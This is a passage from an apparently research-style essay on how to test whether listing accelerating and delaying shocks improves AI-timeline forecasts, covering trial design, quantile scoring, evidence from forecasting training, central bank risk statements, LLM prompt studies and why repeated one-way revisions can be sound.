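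| Case | What people forecast | Both directions covered? | Change measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Arrival of advanced AI | Yes, but with more delaying than accelerating shocks | Final medians only; they can't isolate the effect of argument |
| LEAP, first wave | How the panel would vote on three scenarios for 2030 | Partly; no option for a stall | No |
| Karger and colleagues | The panel's most common choice, with and without a large government programme | Accelerating policy only | Yes, for consistency corrections; the effect was small |
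| METR pilot | Rapid acceleration after various test results | Acceleration only | No |
| AI Futures Project | Arrival without a deliberate slowdown | Some delaying shocks left out on purpose | Yes, for corrections after outside criticism |

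## Testing whether a method improved the forecast

A record of how a forecast changed doesn't show whether it improved. Suppose the hypothetical forecaster runs the paired exercise and moves the median from 2034 to 2032. The same shift could come from finding a real accelerating shock or from picturing an early arrival for half an hour until it felt familiar.

A fair test of the method needs a comparison group and many questions that will be answered soon. The date AI arrives wouldn't be enough to show whether the method helped. The revised median will look better than the original if AI arrives in 2030 and worse if it arrives in 2037. Even a forecaster who tossed a coin to decide whether to move two years earlier or two years later would end up closer to the truth about half the time. Adding forecasters doesn't help much, because 500 people who all moved earlier will mostly be right or wrong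 together.

### A trial with four groups

Researchers could recruit forecasters, ask everyone for a first set of forecasts, and then randomly assign each person to one of four groups.

| Group | What they do for 20 minutes before revising |
|---|---|
| No exercise | Reread the background material on each topic |
| Delays only | List events that would make AI progress slower than the baseline |
| Accelerations only | List events that would make it faster |
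| Both | Spend ten minutes on each list, with half the group starting with delays |

All four groups get the same total time. If the last group had 20 minutes for each list, any gain might come from the extra thinking.

The questions should resolve within a year or two and ask for a quantity on a fixed date, such as the top score on a benchmark at the end of 2027 or an AI company's revenue that year. Questions that ask for a date are harder to score, because some of the events won't have happened when the trial ends. The researchers should choose all the questions before anyone sees a list, and state for each one whether a higher answer means faster progress.

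They also need more questions than it might seem, because the answers will be correlated. If *n* outcomes have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is about as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent outcomes. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 40/8.8, or about 4.5. Questions about hospitals adopting AI or robots working in warehouses would lower the correlation, since they could easily come out slow in a year when benchmark scores come out fast.

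A trial also needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Adjusting for people's first forecasts would roughly halve that number if their scores before and after the exercise have a correlation of 0.7, but a trial with four groups would still need about 800 forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves of LEAP. A panel of that size, divided into four groups, could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, even with the adjustment.

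### Scoring a range with the quantile score

The Brier score suits yes-or-no questions, but these questions have numerical answers, so each forecaster gives a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile. The quantile score rates each of these separately. If a forecaster gives *q* as the percentile at level *τ* (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and the outcome is *y*, then

score = *τ* × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above *q*

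score = (1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if the outcome is below *q*

and lower is better. An outcome one unit above the 90th percentile costs 0.9, while an outcome one unit below it costs 0.1. Raising the 90th percentile slightly therefore saves 0.9 per unit if the outcome is higher and costs 0.1 per unit if it is lower. The saving and the cost balance when the forecaster sees a 90% chance that the outcome is lower, which makes the quantile score, like the Brier score, a proper scoring rule.

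Here is an invented forecaster predicting how long a software task AI will be able to complete by a given date. Before the exercise, the three percentiles are 2, 3.4 and 6 hours, and afterwards they are 2, 4 and 8. If the answer turns out to be 5 hours, the scores before the exercise are

0.1 × (5 − 2) + 0.5 × (5 − 3.4) + 0.1 × (6 − 5) = 1.2

and the scores afterwards are

0.1 × (5 − 2) + 0.5 × (5 − 4) + 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 1.1.

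The revision improved the forecast slightly. But if the answer is 3 hours, the total rises from 0.6 to 1.1, so the same revision made it much worse.

Scores in hours, percentages and dollars can't be averaged directly. One solution is to divide each person's score on a question by the average score on that question in the group that did no exercise. A result of 0.95 then means the person scored 5% better than that average.

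### What would count in favour of the paired exercise

The results could take several forms, and only some of them would support listing both kinds of shock.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Both" beats "no exercise" in fast years and slow years | Searching in both directions improves forecasts |
| "Accelerations only" does best and "delays only" does worst | Progress was faster than people expected that year |
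| All three exercises beat "no exercise" by similar amounts | Listing shocks helps, in whichever direction |
| "Both" changes its lists but not its scores | The exercise produces reasons, not accuracy |

The second row is the easiest to misread. In a year of surprisingly fast progress, any change that shifted forecasts towards faster progress would have improved them, even an accidental one. A good result from that year therefore doesn't show that forecasters should think only about accelerations. The trial should run at least twice, with new questions each time, and the main comparison should average over all the rounds.

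A gain could also come entirely from wider ranges. To check, the researchers can widen every range from the group that did no exercise by 30% and score those forecasts again. If they do as well as the forecasts from the paired exercise, forecasters could get the same benefit by widening their ranges by a fixed percentage, without the exercise. The researchers should choose the 30% in advance, because otherwise they could pick a figure that worked after seeing the results.

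Nobody appears to have run this trial on AI questions. Forecasts of politics and inflation, and experiments with language models, provide evidence on accuracy.

### Training that made forecasts more accurate

The strongest evidence that a short exercise can improve forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive either training or no training. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. A gain of that size would lower an average score of 0.20 to between about 0.188 and 0.178.

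The training taught people to start from base rates (how often similar events had happened), look for other perspectives, update when news arrived, and review their past forecasts for mistakes. It also taught them to leave room for wildcards, the part closest to a list of shocks. Everyone in the trained group received the whole package, so the experiment can't show whether the advice on wildcards helped, did nothing, or did slight harm that the advice on base rates outweighed. Chang and colleagues said that future work should isolate which parts were most effective.

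The result is still encouraging, because it shows that an hour of training can measurably improve accuracy over hundreds of real questions. It also helps the designers of a timelines trial set a realistic target, since an exercise that covers one part of that training would probably improve accuracy by less than 6%.

Random assignment is worth the trouble. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested a video game that teaches people to look for evidence against their own hypotheses. The business students in Paris who were given the game also solved a case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing that it was connected to the game. The worse option was chosen by 59% of those who had already played the game and 72% of those who hadn't yet.

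However, the session a student had signed up for determined whether they trained before or after the case. The trained students also scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. The game might have caused that, or more reflective students might have signed up for earlier sessions. Sellier and colleagues found the same effect after adjusting for those scores, and again among students who trained within a day of the case. That makes selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have ruled it out. The study also measured a single decision with a known right answer, so it shows that people can learn to test a hypothesis better, but not whether this makes their probabilities more accurate.

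### Whether central banks know which way they will be wrong

Central banks have for decades done something close to the last step of a matched shock list. They publish an inflation forecast and then say whether the risks are on the upside or the downside. *How Informative Are Central Bank Assessments of Macroeconomic Risks?* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2012) tested whether inflation tended to come out above forecast when the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank said the risks were on the upside. It found no significant evidence of a systematic link at any horizon from the current quarter to two years ahead.

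Their method would work for AI forecasts too. Both banks published the most likely value of inflation and a distribution around it. When a bank thought the risks were on the upside, the distribution's mean was higher than the most likely value. The working paper, Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2011), divided this gap by the standard deviation to measure the stated risk, and compared it with how far inflation landed above or below the most likely value, in the same units. A graph of the results against the stated risks would slope upward if the risk statements were useful, and would have a slope of 1 if they were perfect.

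The slopes for the Bank of England's forecasts from 1998 to 2010, with 42 to 50 forecasts at each horizon, were mostly close to zero or negative. At four and five quarters ahead they were −0.52 and −1.02, so inflation tended to deviate from the forecast in the opposite direction to the bank's warning. The only clearly positive slope was 0.71, at eight quarters, but it became −0.46 when the researchers analysed that horizon separately. The bank named the right direction only half the time at eight quarters.

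The Riksbank's record of 27 forecasts was too short to judge. Dropping the first forecast from each horizon changed one of the slopes from 0.27 to −1.06. A group that publishes a yearly AI forecast would take 27 years to collect even this much evidence.

A warning can also prevent what it warns about. If a bank sees an upside risk and raises interest rates, inflation may never rise, and the warning will look mistaken. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld reasoned that this should matter more at longer horizons, because interest rates take time to affect prices. The slopes should therefore fall as the horizon lengthens, but they didn't. AI forecasters face the same difficulty whenever governments or companies respond to a forecast of early arrival by slowing down.

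A bank's stated risks might also carry little information because a committee may tilt them to accommodate members who disagree with the main forecast, or use them to hint at future interest rates. A lone forecaster has less reason to do either. But the bank's staff had good data and quick feedback, and still couldn't reliably tell whether their forecasts would be too high or too low. That should lower anyone's confidence in a statement like "my median is 2034, but the risks lean early".

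In April 2026 the European Central Bank described a machine-learning tool that uses many economic indicators to judge whether its inflation forecasts are more likely to be too low or too high. The bank compared the tool's signals with later inflation and concluded that they were informative. The tool learns from a long record of past inflation, but no such record exists for the arrival of advanced AI.

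### Pre-mortem prompts for language models

These exercises are easy to test on language models, because a researcher can put the same question to a model under dozens of prompts without it remembering its earlier answers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts, including a plain control prompt, on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. The study used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, and two versions of Claude 3.5.

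The "premortem" prompt told the model to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely happened, then that it definitely hadn't, and to explain each outcome. The average Brier score fell by 0.008 compared with the control, from a typical level of about 0.21, but the difference wasn't significant (adjusted *p* = 0.774).

That *p*-value looks too high. The paper's unadjusted values seem to include the correction for multiple comparisons already, which would mean the adjusted values are corrected twice. From the reported test statistic, the uncorrected value should be about 0.14, and correcting it once gives 0.40. The effect isn't significant at any of these values, but the prompt could still help. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.019 to a worsening of about 0.003, so the gain could be as large as the smaller ones from Good Judgment's training.

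In a simpler analysis in the same paper, the improvement was 0.013, which was significant only before correction (adjusted *p* = 0.089). In a second study, which added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the pre-mortem with a prompt to imagine different scenarios. The main analysis found no significant change. The wording may have contributed to this result, since it placed the model a year in the future for questions that resolved within weeks.

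Two other prompts clearly made the forecasts worse, even though they sound rigorous. Telling a model to update a prior step by step using Bayes' rule worsened the score by 0.030, and asking for five candidate answers and then a choice among them worsened it by 0.033.

These models are now old, and work on newer ones has tested related prompts but has not repeated the pre-mortem. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked models including GPT-5.1, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 to predict the results of economics studies. One alternative prompt had them consider a mixture of scenarios, and another had them consider a reference class of similar research. Neither consistently improved accuracy across models. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) studied a model that overreacted to recent information. Prompts, including one that named the bias, reduced the overreaction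 but did not eliminate it, and correcting it required retraining the model.

Showing a model a forecast from another source may work better than asking it to think again. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became significantly more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, but copies of a single model did not improve when they did the same. This fits the advice to recruit critics who sincerely disagree, though models and people may benefit from criticism for different reasons.

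A list of reasons also may not reflect what drives a forecast. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the questions their forecasts would depend on. They then generated many forecasts of each event, about 30 for each of 15 news questions and nine for each of 59 basketball games, and looked for the factual questions on which those forecasts disagreed. The two sets of questions overlapped less than they would have under random shuffling. For a possible airline bankruptcy, for instance, a model named the company's cash reserves in advance, but that question matters to the disagreement only if the forecasts differ on it.

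Reber and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and nobody knows whether people are better at this. The result is a reason for the trial to record which shocks people listed and which numbers they then changed. If the changes are largely unrelated to the listed shocks, a longer list can't have improved the score.

### What a short-range AI question can show

On 8 May, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, just short of the 3.4 hours that LEAP's median expert had forecast for the end of 2026. The question asks for the longest horizon that any model achieves in 2026, so the answer can rise but not fall. The median expert could still be right if progress stopped almost immediately.

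The forecast started from a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April, so reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would require doubling about every seven months. If the horizon grew at that pace from the May result, it would be about 6.6 hours by the end of the year. But new records come in jumps, when a company finishes a model and METR tests it, so one early jump is weak evidence that the underlying pace is faster. The date of each answer also matters, because the survey stayed open until 11 May and anyone who answered in the last three days could have looked up the new record.

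In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so progress after 2026 would have to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. These are medians of separate questions, and a single panelist may not hold both views. Someone running a reversal test could ask the experts which delays they had in mind and how likely they thought it was that progress would speed up instead.

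A second question shows how a small benchmark can make a forecasting error look large. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a set of hard programming problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. But a comment on the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had already solved three between them.

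As with Todd's misses, a baseline that was too slow would explain both results just as well as a neglected accelerating shock. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to ask each forecaster for a baseline and a list of shocks before the outcome is known. If progress then beats the baseline with no unusual event, the baseline was too slow. If it beats the baseline because of a new training method that wasn't on the list, the forecaster neglected a shock.

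Short-range questions also leave out most of what a long forecast depends on. A forecaster could predict every benchmark result in 2027 correctly and still be badly wrong about whether those abilities amount to AGI. A two-year trial mostly tests how well people handle near-term shocks, because later events, such as a treaty in 2031 or a discovery in 2033, can't affect the score.

### Repeated revisions in one direction

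A forecaster who has made no mistake can easily make a run of revisions in one direction, even though a good forecaster's possible revisions average out to zero. A median that keeps moving earlier therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster is ignoring accelerating shocks, though people sometimes conclude that it does.

Ordinary learning is one way a forecast can move earlier several times in a row without any shock. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a fast trend and a slow trend, and each new quarter's data is twice as likely under the fast one. Over three such quarters, the probability of the fast trend rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, and the forecast moves earlier each time.

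A possible delay that doesn't happen has the same effect. A forecaster might see a 10% chance in each of the next three years, 30% in total, of a war that would delay AI by five years. This adds 1.5 years to the expected date. After a year without war, the remaining chance is 20/90, or 22%, and the expected delay falls to 1.1 years. It falls to 0.6 years after two years and to zero after three. There is a 70% chance that no war happens in those three years, in which case outsiders will see three revisions towards earlier dates and suspect the forecaster of neglecting accelerations, although the forecaster had properly allowed for a delay.

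Revisions towards later dates can also happen when the original forecast was sound. If AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the median arrival date is always about six and a half years away, so it becomes a year later with every year that passes without an arrival. The chance of five such revisions in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Forecasters also read the same news, so 20 people moving their forecasts earlier in the same month may amount to one piece of evidence. Averages can also hide movement in opposite directions. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's returning experts raised their average estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 by 0.20 points on a ten-level scale, and its returning superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than a point, but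 11% lowered it by more than a point. The institute compared the same people both times, which at least rules out a change in who was answering.

A log of the reasons for revisions would be much better evidence than the direction of the revisions. Each time forecasters change a number, they can record whether the reason was a new trend, a shock on their list, a shock missing from it, or a risk they had allowed for that has now passed. If unlisted accelerating events caused most of a forecaster's moves to earlier dates, but unlisted delays caused few of the moves to later dates, the list was probably one-sided.
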